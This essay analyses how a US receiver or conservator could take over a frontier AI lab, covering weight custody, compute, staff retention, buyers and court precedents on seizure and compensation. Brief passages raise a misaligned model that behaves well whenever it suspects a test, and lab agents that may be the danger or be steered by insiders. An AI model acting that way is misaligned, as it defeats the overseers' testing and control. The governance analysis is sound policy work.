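California has built a ladder of this sort for a company whose failures kill people. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) supplies power to much of the state, and its equipment has started several deadly wildfires, including the 2018 Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. The company filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, facing some $30 billion of fire claims. When the California Public Utilities Commission approved its reorganisation in May 2020, it added a six-step process for dealing with future safety failures:

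1. PG&E writes a plan to correct the problem and reports on its progress.
2. The commission oversees management and operations more closely.
3. An independent monitor goes in.
4. A chief restructuring officer takes charge of the repairs.
5. The commission seeks a receiver.
6. The commission reviews PG&E's licence to operate and may revoke it.

Particular events, such as falling behind on a wildfire plan or causing a destructive fire through poor safety practices, trigger particular steps. PG&E would normally move through the steps one at a time, but the commission can start at a higher one. A state law of June 2020 also provided for a non-profit successor, Golden State Energy, that could take over the system if PG&E lost its licence. Without a successor, the threat to revoke the licence would not have been credible, because customers would still have needed electricity.

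In April 2021 the commission put PG&E on step one of the ladder, after finding that less than 5% of the company's extra tree-clearing in 2020 had been along its 20 most dangerous power lines. That July a tree touched a PG&E line and started the Dixie Fire, which burned nearly a million acres. PG&E stayed on step one until December 2022, when the commission returned it to ordinary oversight.

The first step may have worked, since PG&E changed where it cut trees. But even the Dixie Fire didn't move the company up a step, so the top steps may be mostly for show. The truth is probably somewhere in between, because a receiver couldn't have cleared the trees much faster. The first step was based on something an inspector can count. A lab's regulator could similarly count the people who can copy the weights, or the days it takes to close a known security hole. But escalating one step at a time is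 slow. PG&E spent 20 months on one step, and a stolen copy of a model could do its damage in that time.

### Rules and discretion

The savings and loan crisis is the classic argument against letting officials decide when to take over a failing bank. American savings institutions held long-term mortgages at fixed rates, and when interest rates rose sharply around 1980, many owed more than their mortgages were worth. Their regulator, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, cut the capital they had to hold from 5% to 4% and then 3%, and loosened the accounting rules. It had reasons for this forbearance, since the insurance fund was too small to pay for closing every insolvent institution and lower rates might have rescued some. But owners with nothing left to lose gambled with insured deposits, and the clean-up eventually cost taxpayers about $124 billion.

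Discretion also invited lobbying. In April 1987, five senators who had received political donations from Charles Keating met the regulators examining his company, Lincoln Savings. The examiners recommended a takeover the next month, but the Bank Board took the case away from them, and Lincoln stayed open until 1989.

A lab's regulator would have the same excuses for waiting as a bank's, and could also argue that closing an American lab would help China. But the June export order against Anthropic suggests that officials can also act too quickly. Rules against delay would do little to restrain an administration eager to seize a lab it disliked.

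Fixed rules have a different weakness in AI, where they can quickly become outdated. Labs have faced this problem with their own safety policies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that the third version of Anthropic's policy abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. He has a point, because a threshold tied to a test is useless once every model passes it. Still, a company that can relax its own rule when the rule becomes burdensome is in much the same position as the Bank Board in 1982.

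One compromise is to fix the deadline and leave the remedy open, as the 90-day rule for banks does. Suppose a lab with a model above some capability threshold fails a break-in test. It would get 30 days to fix the problem. If it failed again, the regulator would have to either appoint a conservator or explain in writing why a milder measure would work better. The milder measure would need a second agency's agreement, and the regulator would have to justify it and get that agreement again every 90 days. In an emergency the regulator could act sooner, but only with a temporary order such as freezing access to the weights, not a takeover. This would work for poor security, and similar deadlines could cover a lack of cash or a refusal to admit examiners. It wouldn't work for a misaligned model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test, because nobody would know when the deadline should start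 running.

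## Could a receiver actually run the lab?

A receiver who took over a frontier lab might try to stop it, preserve it or keep it at the frontier. Stopping the lab means switching off its models and halting any training. Preserving it means keeping the current models running and the weights secure until somebody decides what happens to the company. Keeping it at the frontier also requires building new models as good as its rivals'. A receiver could probably stop a lab in a day, and could preserve one for some months with enough money. Keeping a lab at the frontier would be much harder, because the people who know how to build the next model are free to leave. A bank's receiver hardly has this problem, since borrowers still owe their mortgage payments whether or not the bank develops anything new.

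### Finding every copy of the weights

A receiver possesses the weights once it has a copy it can run. It has exclusive control only if nobody else can run one, which is much harder to establish. A lab with millions of customers keeps many copies on servers that belong to several cloud companies and may be in several countries. The lab itself may be unable to access some copies. In its dispute with the Pentagon, for example, Anthropic gave evidence that it can't access a model after delivering it.

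The receiver would need a list of every account that can read the weights, and some of those accounts may belong to software. More than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four AI agents running at once, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). An agent might keep running after the person who started it loses access. But cancelling every account on Friday night would also lock out the engineers who keep the service running. It would make more sense to first remove the ability to copy weights out of the lab's systems, which few people need, and review all other access over the weekend.

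Cloud companies could help by freezing accounts and handing over logs of who had read which files. Foreign providers might refuse, much as Nexperia's main Chinese plant broke away from its Dutch managers. If the lab encrypts its weights and holds the keys in the United States, the receiver could withdraw the keys and make a foreign copy useless. This would work only if nobody abroad had already made an unencrypted copy.

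In the long run, a government might guard the weights better than the lab did. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND Corporation finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing weights. The takeover weekend would be dangerous, though, because the new managers wouldn't yet know what normal activity looked like and some angry employees would still have access.

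Meanwhile the weights would be losing value. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, writes that a seized model would fall behind the best commercial models within a quarter and might be worse within a year than what skilled hobbyists can run on their own machines. If, for illustration, a model's value halved every six months, weights worth $100 billion at the takeover would lose about $11 billion in the first month.

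The decline may also be getting faster. According to The Rundown AI, METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If rival labs are speeding up in the same way, a receiver has less time to find a buyer. A model's danger fades more slowly than its price, since an outdated model can still be good enough for a cyberattack.

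### Keeping the rented machines

A receiver that held the weights but had no compute could not run the models. Anthropic's main hosts are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and it also has deals with SpaceX. The total of its commitments depends on what is counted. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives $441 billion in its headline, while Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) gives about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure.

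Anthropic has committed to spending billions on compute, but its customers haven't made promises on anything like that scale. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that they can leave at any time. A receiver would therefore inherit fixed bills and revenue that might shrink every day.

If a contract lets the host cancel when its customer becomes insolvent or changes owners, the receiver would need the host's consent to keep using its compute. A law copied from bank receivership would block most cancellations for 90 days. The receiver would still have to pay for what it used, and the SpaceX compute alone could cost about $9 billion over that period. A foreign court might ignore the 90-day rule.

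The same law would let the receiver repudiate contracts it didn't need, so it wouldn't have to pay anything like $895 billion. A receiver that only wanted to preserve the lab could stop training new models and give up the machines used to train them. Much of the loss would then fall on the cloud companies and data-centre builders. If they had borrowed heavily to build for this one customer, their lenders could be in trouble too. This is probably the most likely way for a lab's failure to become a financial crisis, and a receiver that dropped leases to save money could make the crisis worse.

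The hosts' patience would depend on why the lab failed. When chips are scarce, a host can rent the same machines to a rival within days and has little reason to accept late payment. In an AI crash, there may be no other tenant, so the host would probably accept lower rent rather than none. Labs are more likely to become insolvent in a crash, which gives a receiver a better bargaining position than the size of the bills suggests.

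### What money can buy from the staff

The Thirteenth Amendment bans forced labour, and American courts don't order people to stay in a job they want to leave. California, where the biggest independent labs are based, also doesn't enforce contract clauses that bar people from joining a competitor, so a researcher could resign and start at a rival two days later.

A receiver can offer retention pay, as the FDIC did at Silicon Valley Bank. This would be cheap compared with a lab's other costs. If 300 people were essential and each got $2 million to stay for three months, the total would be $600 million, about as much as six days of the SpaceX compute could cost. With that, the receiver could probably keep most of the people who run the servers, look after security and answer customers. It could also make part of the payment depend on a proper handover, with written notes on how the systems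 work.

Money would do much less to keep the leading researchers. According to jhallard, a surprising number of them already have tens or hundreds of millions of dollars and care more about the mission, prestige and interesting problems. Meta hired top researchers from other labs with pay packages in the tens of millions and, in jhallard's view, still hadn't caught up by early 2026. Knowledge of how to build a frontier model is spread across many specialists who are used to working together, so a receiver who keeps three-quarters of them may keep much less than three-quarters of the lab's ability to build one.

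A receiver would also find it hard to tell whether the people who stayed were trying. It could count the staff at their desks and the hours of uninterrupted service, but jhallard argues that the government would struggle to observe how quickly a lab turns research ideas into better models.

Lab employees own shares, which would probably become worthless if an insolvent lab went into receivership. A conservator leaves the shares in place, so staff at a solvent lab would still have a financial reason to repair it. Officials could lose that advantage by requiring security clearances for ordinary work, since many researchers are foreign citizens and might not be able to get them.

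### Does seizing a lab destroy it?

The essay by jhallard mainly argues that coercion destroys what the government wanted to control. In its imagined future, the government first makes Anthropic supply an existing model on the Pentagon's terms, then demands the newest one, and finally forces the company to retrain it so that it stops refusing military requests. The staff comply, but they work fewer late nights and spend more time on paperwork that protects them from blame. The retraining takes twice as long as usual.

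Three or four important people then leave within a month, probably starting with senior alignment researchers. Their teams have to reorganise, which slows everyone else. Investors value the company less because they see that the government might take its technology, just when it needs new money for compute it has already ordered. The cloud companies depend on those orders, so the government guarantees the orders in return for board seats, more oversight and more classified work. These conditions slow the lab further. Employees' shares lose their value, customers leave, and the government ends up in control of a lab that is no longer at the frontier.

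This is a scenario, and jhallard says the specifics are invented. It contains no data on how many researchers would resign or how far a lab's value would fall. Each step is plausible, but one might not lead to the next. For instance, investors might expect the government to be a generous customer, and a lab might easily replace four senior people.

Events have so far gone better for Anthropic than they did in the scenario. By October 2026 it had been through the Pentagon's ban and the 19 days without two of its best models. It still had the $131 billion on hand that Mowshowitz counted, and it went public the next month. Fortune reported that revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, which was much slower than the 144% of the quarter before but doesn't suggest that customers were leaving in large numbers. However, nobody forced Anthropic to retrain a model, and a court blocked part of the pressure.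 The staff may even have become more loyal because the company was standing up for its principles. The year is decent evidence that investors will tolerate a fight with the government, but we can infer little from it about what they would do after a takeover.

The reason for the takeover would also affect who stayed. In the scenario, the government wants staff to do something many of them think is wrong. A receiver for an insolvent lab arrives after fundraising has failed and may be the only person able to pay salaries. A receiver for an unsafe lab might find allies inside it. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Researchers with that view might well stay to help a receiver improve security but quit if asked to remove safeguards.

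So the argument is convincing if the receiver has to keep the lab at the frontier against its researchers' wishes, but much weaker if the goal is to preserve the lab, which takes fewer people and less inspiration.

### Could AI agents replace the people who leave?

Every frontier lab is trying to automate its own research, and jhallard admits that this could undermine the whole argument. A lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers breaks under pressure, but one in which 15 executives oversee mostly automated research would be more like a defence contractor, and the government has decades of experience with those. On this view, the government could wait until the staff had little power to resist.

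The best test of this is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, which estimated that in October the company's agents completed without help 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. If each longer task were equivalent to two shorter ones, each with an independent 46% chance of success, agents would complete only about 21% of them. Agents seem to be better at long tasks than that, or researchers are good at choosing which long tasks to give them.

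The figures are hard to apply to a takeover because they cover only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, and The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks changed during the year. If the researchers left, nobody would be there to pick suitable tasks or notice an agent's mistakes.

The agents' strengths also don't match a receiver's needs very well. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a trained model for its users. Agents could therefore help a skeleton staff monitor a half-finished training run. They would be less help with the software that serves customers, although keeping existing software running is usually easier than writing more of it.

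OpenAI also surveyed 101 people about what share of their team they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents. The median answer was 40%. Taken literally, this means that a lab that lost 40% of its staff but kept its agents would be about as productive as one with all its staff and no agents. That would be enough to preserve the lab and perhaps make modest improvements, but its rivals would have both their full staff and agents.

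Research ideas still come largely from people, though this is changing. Researchers interviewed by OpenAI complained about the agents' judgment and credited humans with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own edge in ideas would last.

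A study by Epoch AI, an outside research organisation, suggests something similar. It covered 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex. On 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, they produced code that would have taken an experienced engineer more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. Other AI models estimated these times, and Epoch treats the estimates only as an upper limit on the time saved. If engineers really are becoming this productive, a receiver would need to keep fewer of them, though each departure would do more harm.

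At the end of 2026, the staff still have enough leverage to decide whether a lab stays at the frontier. They probably have less than when jhallard was writing, and the trend is fast enough that a law passed in 2027 might apply to a very different kind of lab. Automation would help a receiver most at an insolvent lab, where nobody has a particular reason to distrust the agents. At an unsafe lab, the agents may be the danger the receiver was sent to address, and at a captured lab, the insiders may have been instructing them.

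### Who would pay the bills

Anthropic is healthy, but its operating costs give an idea of how much money a receiver would need. They were about $190 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, based on the revenue and operating loss that Fortune reported from a securities filing. The bank figures come from the FDIC.

| | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, third quarter of 2026 | 17 |
| Anthropic's operating loss, same quarter | 0.567 |
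| Anthropic's operating costs, same quarter | about 17.6 |
| Anthropic's future spending commitments | about 895 |
| FDIC insurance fund, end of 2025 | 153.9 |
| Premiums that banks paid into the fund, fourth quarter of 2025 | 3.0 |

The fund has grown since then. The FDIC (2026) reports that it equaled 1.48% of insured deposits at the end of June, up from 1.42% in December, so its balance was probably a little over $160 billion.

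Anthropic's commitments are nearly six times the size of the fund at the end of 2025, but a receiver could repudiate many of them. The gap between revenue and costs matters more. If half of Anthropic's revenue disappeared and its costs stayed the same, the gap would be about $9 billion a quarter, and a fund of that size would last about four years. But costs will rise as more of the compute contracts begin, and a fund this large takes a long time to build. The premiums banks paid in one quarter would cover Anthropic's operating costs for only 16 days.

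The FDIC's fund exists to protect bank depositors, so an insolvent lab's receiver would need some combination of customers' payments, public loans and credit from the hosts.

The hosts are the most natural lenders, because they would lose a huge customer if the lab closed. They would want repayment before the older creditors, as lenders to bankrupt companies usually do. They might also want a say in who buys the lab, and the receiver should refuse that. A Treasury loan would avoid this conflict of interest, but would give politicians more influence over how the receiver ran the company.

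An unsafe lab could often pay for its own conservatorship. Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, enough to cover costs at their third-quarter level for nearly two years without revenue. A captured lab might also have plenty of money, provided the receiver took control of its bank accounts before the insiders did.

Stopping a lab is easy but can be expensive. If Anthropic had no revenue for two weeks and kept paying all its usual costs, it would lose about $2.7 billion, and some of its customers wouldn't come back. A receiver who planned a long stop would have to start dropping compute contracts, and might not be able to get the same machines back.

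### Who could buy it

The most likely buyers are the lab's cloud providers and its rivals, and Google is both to Anthropic. Selling the lab to one of them would keep the service running but remove an independent competitor, much as the sale of First Republic made JPMorgan bigger.

A private equity firm or a group of large customers could buy the lab and keep it independent. Such a buyer would need the staff to stay and the hosts to keep supplying compute, so it would probably offer less money and want more guarantees. The receiver could also follow the FDIC's plan for a megabank and give creditors shares in a new company. Since the hosts would be among the biggest creditors, the law would have to limit their votes or make them sell their shares within a few years.

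Because weights are easy to copy, a receiver could license the same model to four companies, whereas the FDIC can sell a mortgage only once. Customers would then have a choice of suppliers, and no single rival would get the whole benefit. But each buyer would pay less for a model that its competitors also had, and thieves would have more places to steal it from. This approach could work for a model that is commercially useful but not especially dangerous.

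Research would be the hardest part to sell separately. Another lab can put extra chips to use quickly, but jhallard argues that a rival may struggle to absorb the lab's technical methods, which depend on how it designed its models and on unwritten knowledge. Splitting up the lab might therefore reduce concentration but destroy most of what made it a frontier lab.

### The first 72 hours

Suppose that the takeover begins on a Friday evening, as bank takeovers often do, and that a law gives the receiver or conservator the powers it needs.

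| | Insolvent lab | Unsafe lab | Captured lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement | Arrange cash and talk to the main hosts | Identify the dangerous models and the weakest security | Get a court to confirm who the proper board is |
| Friday night | Keep the service running, restrict copying, offer retention pay | Restrict the dangerous models, pause training, bring in a security team | Have the hosts close the insiders' accounts and protect the backups |
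| Saturday and Sunday | Sort the contracts and brief possible buyers | Fix the worst weaknesses and test again | Bring back staff whom the insiders locked out, and search the logs for copying |
| Monday | Open as usual and begin the sale | Restore the services that testers have cleared | Return everyday decisions to the board |
| Main risk | The money or the engineers run out | The tests miss the danger | The insiders already have a copy elsewhere |

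An insolvent lab is the case most like a failed bank. The receiver mainly has to reassure people that the service will continue and that they will be paid. It has no reason to change the models or the safety rules the weekend it takes over, and staff who disagree about AI policy can still agree that customers need a working product. The job is familiar, though a receiver could still fail at it for lack of cash.

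At an unsafe lab, the conservator would depend on the staff to explain the danger. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that in a government-run project, technical staff as well as leaders should be able to call an emergency pause, and that people with safety concerns should have a representative who can speak for them anonymously. Both ideas would suit a conservator who doesn't yet know which managers to trust. Warnings also have to arrive quickly. She describes a 1959 American system for urgent intelligence that, in its first year, cut the time critical reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

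If poor security is the problem, a conservator can make a real difference in 72 hours by sharply reducing the number of people with access to the weights. If the lab's model is misaligned, the conservator could switch it off but would be no better than the old managers at working out when to switch it back on. The conservator should also avoid using that model to check the lab's code or write the security fixes, which might be inconvenient in a lab where agents do much of that work.

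A lab's use of rented compute helps the receiver only when insiders have captured the lab and locked everyone else out. The insiders still need somebody's machines to run a frontier model, and the hosts can cut them off without entering the building. This wouldn't work if the lab had its own data centres. The court also has to rule first, even if the judge has only a few hours, so that the hosts know whose orders to follow. If the insiders have already hidden a copy and can find enough compute elsewhere, the receiver could have the proper board back in charge by Monday and still not have exclusive control of the weights. The police and the intelligence agencies would then have to find the missing copy.

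## Would the courts allow it, and what would owners be paid?

A President who took control of a lab without an act of Congress would probably lose in court. If Congress had passed a resolution law, the owners would have a much weaker case for stopping the takeover and would mostly be arguing about compensation. How much they could win would depend on whether the lab was solvent and how far judges would treat it like a bank.

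### The steel mills

During the Korean War, the steelworkers' union called a national strike for 12:01 a.m. on 9 April 1952. A few hours before the strike was due to start, President Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The seizure was much milder than a receivership. The companies' presidents stayed on as managers for the government, and shareholders could still receive dividends unless the Secretary decided otherwise.

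The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) that the President's authority had to come from Congress or the Constitution, and that neither had authorised the seizure. Two statutes allowed seizures, one of them part of the Defense Production Act, but the government admitted it hadn't met their conditions and said one of the procedures was too slow for the crisis. Congress had also considered letting the government seize plants in labour disputes in 1947 and had rejected the idea.

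Black added that Congress could authorise the taking of private property for public use, so a resolution law would remove the main objection to Truman's order. The Robert H. Jackson Center's *The Three-Part Framework, Jackson's Youngstown Opinion* calls Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion the gold standard for analysing executive power. Under that opinion, a President's power is greatest with Congress's approval, uncertain when Congress hasn't taken a position, and weakest against Congress's will. If Congress voted down a resolution law, a President who seized a lab anyway would therefore be in a worse legal position than before the vote.

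Truman's lawyers also argued that the companies could wait and claim compensation later. The Court doubted that the companies could recover anything for a seizure that officials had no authority to make, and thought the damage would be hard to measure. A lab's owners therefore have a good chance of getting the lab back if the government seizes it without a statute, but they may have to accept compensation instead if a statute authorises the seizure.

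The steel companies got their final ruling 55 days after the seizure, which is fast for the Supreme Court. A lab could lose many of its researchers in that time.

### Taking over first and holding the hearing later

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take anyone's property without due process of law, which usually means notice and a hearing beforehand. Bank regulators take over institutions without a prior hearing. The leading case that lets them do so arose from a savings institution in Long Beach, California, which a federal conservator took over without warning on 20 May 1946. The institution had about $26 million of assets, $1.3 million more than it needed to pay its debts. In *Mallonee v. Fahey* (1946), the federal District Court for the Southern District of California called it "entirely solvent" and struck down the takeover law because Congress had set no standards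 for using it and had not required a hearing.

In *Fahey v. Mallonee* (1947), the Supreme Court reversed the lower court's decision. Regulators had accused the managers of falsifying records and using the institution for personal gain, and said that a director had removed a $50,000 cheque while examiners were at work. Nobody had tested these charges, because the shareholders had obtained an order stopping the hearing that regulators offered after the takeover.

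Jackson, who also wrote this opinion, gave several reasons for letting regulators act first. A savings institution could lose its customers' confidence during a public investigation. Regulators had published their grounds for a takeover, which were the usual ones in banking law, and long experience had shown how to apply them. The institution had also accepted a federal charter that made it subject to this law, so it couldn't keep the charter and reject the conditions.

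The case is a useful precedent for taking over an unsafe lab because the court allowed the takeover of a solvent institution. But most of Jackson's reasoning depends on the history of banking. AI labs have no federal charter, and no regulator has decades of experience in deciding when to remove a lab's managers. Jackson contrasted banking with laws that deal with new problems across many industries. Congress would therefore need to write precise grounds for a takeover into a law for AI labs, such as failing two break-in tests 30 days apart, rather than leave an agency to define "unsafe".

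Outside banking, courts have also let officials seize property before a hearing. In 1908 the Supreme Court allowed Chicago to seize spoiled poultry from a cold store and hold any hearing later. In 1974 it allowed Puerto Rico to seize a yacht involved in a drugs case without warning the owner, partly because someone could have sailed it away. Model weights are much easier to hide than a yacht, so these cases would strongly support freezing access to the weights for a few days.

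The precedents give less support for replacing a lab's whole management. Since 1976 courts have generally weighed what the owner could lose, how likely officials are to make a mistake, and how urgently the government needs to act. A lab's owner could lose a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and the risk of a mistake is high if most alarms about dangerous models are false. The safest design is probably an immediate freeze, with a hearing within days before a conservator takes full control. Insolvency can usually be seen months ahead, so the government would need a stronger reason to skip the hearing, such as a real risk that customers and staff would leave.

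Congress could copy the Long Beach arrangement by licensing frontier labs and listing the grounds for conservatorship in each licence. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, see little due-process risk in requiring labs to get approval for their models, though they advise lawmakers to define what a lab is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. A company waiting for permission has less to lose than one that already owns the weights, so a licensing law would be legally safest if Congress passed it before needing to use it.

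### The unanswered question about 24 hours

Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act gives a financial company a hearing before a takeover, but the judge has only 24 hours to rule. Several states challenged Title II, partly because it lets the government change the order in which creditors get paid. They argued that it violated due process, gave officials too much power, and broke the Constitution's requirement that bankruptcy laws be uniform.

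In *State Natl Bank of Big Springs v. Lew* (2015), the D.C. Circuit held that the states had no standing, because they hadn't shown the kind of injury that lets someone sue, and that their claim was premature. Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, wrote the opinion. The court therefore never decided whether one day is enough for court review. A company facing a real petition would have standing, but its lawyers would have to prepare a major constitutional case overnight, in a sealed proceeding. If Congress copied Title II for AI labs, it would be adopting a procedure that no court has approved. Allowing three or four days would be easier to defend, especially if a freeze on copying the weights removed most of the urgency.

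The uniformity argument could matter more for labs than for banks because there are few frontier labs. In 1982 the Supreme Court struck down a bankruptcy law that Congress had written for a single failed railway, the Rock Island. A law aimed at one named lab would be open to the same challenge. A law covering every company above some threshold would be safer, even if only five companies qualified at first.

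### Are model weights speech?

A lab might also argue that the government was restricting its speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model, because engineers write them in readable text and discuss them with each other. They think it probably doesn't protect the weights, because these are instructions to a machine and people don't debate the trillions of individual parameters.

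Mark and Scher's main precedent is a 1990s case about Snuffle, an encryption program whose author, Daniel Bernstein, needed an arms-export licence to publish it. The courts sided with Bernstein and protected the source code, which people can read. But as Mark and Scher interpret the appeal ruling, the judges didn't extend this protection to the version that only a machine can read. The ruling isn't binding on later courts, and the law on software remains unsettled.

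One objection is that a language model's function is to produce expression, so judges can't neatly separate its functional parts from its expressive ones the way they might with a skyscraper's lift shafts and façade. Mark and Scher consider this objection but still think weights are too far removed from human communication to be protected. They do expect courts to protect what people write with a model. A campaigner who drafts a leaflet with Claude is still speaking, even if the wording isn't quite what the campaigner had in mind.

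A receiver's reason for acting will probably matter more in court than the legal status of the weights. Switching off a model for everyone because it helps hackers has nothing to do with anyone's opinions. Retraining it to praise the administration would give both the lab and its customers a strong First Amendment claim. So would taking over a lab because its executives had criticised officials. A judge has already found that the government retaliated against Anthropic for criticism.

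Courts might also stop a receiver from barring the lab's researchers from publishing. The receiver could claim the same right as any employer to keep research secret, but it is also a public official, and courts nearly always reject government orders that block publication in advance. Mark and Scher say the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety to justify such an order. These legal claims would limit what a receiver could do with a lab, but probably wouldn't stop one from taking custody of the weights.

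### When the government owes compensation

A claim for just compensation normally doesn't stop a lawful takeover. The owners sue for money afterwards, usually in the U.S. Court of Federal Claims.

Bank owners have done badly when they sue for compensation after a government takeover. Federal officials put Saratoga Savings and Loan into conservatorship and then receivership. Its owner, California Housing Securities, argued that officials had physically taken its property by occupying the premises and controlling the assets. In 1992 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for these claims, rejected the argument. It held that the owner had never had a right to keep the government out, because Saratoga had joined a heavily regulated industry in which the government could always take control.

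The same court followed this reasoning in 1994 for Golden Pacific, a New York bank that regulators had closed in 1985. The parent company had disputed that the bank was insolvent. The court held that the owners weren't entitled to compensation, because they should have expected the FDIC to take control if the regulator decided the bank was insolvent. In 2022 the court used these cases to reject takings claims by shareholders of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, who had mostly lost in *Collins* eight months earlier.

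A lab's owners could rely on two more recent Supreme Court decisions. The first, *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), concerned a federal programme that made raisin growers hand over part of their crop, 47% in one season, to keep prices up. The government argued that growers who objected could sell their grapes for other uses. The Court held that the programme was a taking, because selling raisins isn't a special favour that the government can grant in return for part of the crop. It didn't matter that growers kept a right to some of any proceeds. A receivership leaves shareholders with a similar claim to anything left over.

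In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that it was a taking for California to let union organisers visit farms, even for at most three hours a day on 120 days a year. But it also said that health and safety inspections generally aren't takings, so putting examiners inside a lab should be fairly safe from a takings claim. A receiver who took control of the weights and excluded the owners would go much further than either the organisers or the examiners.

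These cases don't clearly overrule the banking ones, because banks accept takeover rules in return for deposit insurance and a charter, which labs don't get. The government's best reply comes from *Horne*, where the Court distinguished raisins from dangerous pesticides. The Court had earlier let the government require pesticide makers to disclose valuable trade secrets in return for permission to sell their products. A judge who saw frontier models as similar to pesticides might accept conservatorship as a condition of a licence if it were closely related to the danger.

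The government may also owe nothing if it only prevents harm. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court let Virginia cut down red cedar trees, without paying for their value, because they carried a disease that was killing nearby apple orchards. By that logic, a conservator could lock up dangerous weights without paying for the lost sales. But if the conservator then used the same model for military work, the government would be benefiting from the owners' property and would probably have to pay for it.

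The government can also owe compensation for running a business. In 1943 it seized coal mines to prevent a strike, and mine managers put up signs marking the mines as government property. One company, Pewee Coal, later won a little over $2,200 for losses caused by a wage increase under government control. A conservator who ran a frontier lab at a loss for public reasons could face a claim for billions of dollars.

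### What AIG's shareholders won

The government's 2008 rescue of AIG is the best test of what shareholders can win when officials exceed their powers. The Federal Reserve demanded a 79.9% stake in the company in return for its $85 billion loan. Starr International, a large shareholder run by AIG's former chief executive Maurice Greenberg, sued for tens of billions of dollars.

In 2015 Judge Thomas Wheeler ruled that the Federal Reserve had no legal power to take the shares. He still awarded Starr nothing, even though the government eventually made a profit of about $22.7 billion on the rescue. His reason was that without the rescue AIG would have gone bankrupt and its shareholders would probably have lost everything, whereas the rescue left them with a fifth of a surviving company.

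The Federal Circuit set aside the finding of illegality in 2017. It held that the claim belonged to AIG rather than to individual shareholders, and AIG's board had decided not to sue. Shareholders would face a greater obstacle in a receivership, because the receiver takes over the company's right to sue and would have to use it against the government. Some courts have let shareholders sue in the company's name when a receiver has this kind of conflict of interest. A law for AI labs could avoid the argument over who can sue by letting the old board keep a small budget and the right to bring one case about the takeover.

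Starr won no money because AIG was in a desperate position, and the judge concluded that its shareholders would have lost everything anyway. That reasoning wouldn't have applied if the Federal Reserve had taken four-fifths of a healthy company. The owners of an insolvent lab should therefore expect little compensation, while the owners of a profitable one could have a very large claim.

### Taking only the shares that carry control

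Just compensation is usually market value, or what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, suggests that the government could pay much less by choosing carefully what to take. Porcaro starts with the example of a simple company that has 100 million shares worth $2 each. Taking all of them would cost $200 million. Taking 51% would cost $102 million and give the government the same control, though the remaining shareholders might sue if their shares lost value.

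Many technology companies separate voting power from economic ownership. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta's stock but controls 61% of the votes. At Anthropic the separation is almost complete. The Class T stock held by its Long-Term Benefit Trust and the founders' Class F share carry the controlling votes, but neither class has any economic rights, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026).

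| What the government takes | Porcaro's simple company | Anthropic, at a value of $1.4 trillion | Would it control Anthropic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the stock with economic value | $200 million | $1.4 trillion | No |
| 51% of that stock | $102 million | $714 billion | No |
| Only the Class T and Class F shares | Not applicable | Unknown, but perhaps far less | Yes |

The second option doesn't work at Anthropic because Class A shares, the kind sold to the public, together can never have more than 49.9% of the vote. The trust and the founders would still control the company even if the government bought all the other shares. But the government could choose the whole board by taking one Class T share and one Class F share.

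The government would need both the Class T and Class F shares to control Anthropic. With only the Class T share, it could elect a majority of directors, but the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. With only the Class F share, it would win most shareholder votes but choose a minority of the board. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that the Class F share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the seven founders in it for 90 days. A seizure law would therefore have to specify whether the share survives under government ownership.

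Porcaro thinks a court would value the two shares, which carry no right to any profits, above zero but perhaps well below $1.4 trillion. Courts normally base compensation on what the owner has lost, not what the government has gained. The trustees have no financial stake, so the trust has lost almost nothing in money. The founders have lost their control but keep about 240 million Class A shares each. Control would cost $14 billion if a court valued it at 1% of the company, and $280 billion at 20%. There is little market evidence for choosing between these figures. Alphabet's non-voting shares trade only slightly below its ordinary voting shares, but buying the voting shares doesn't give anyone control of Alphabet.

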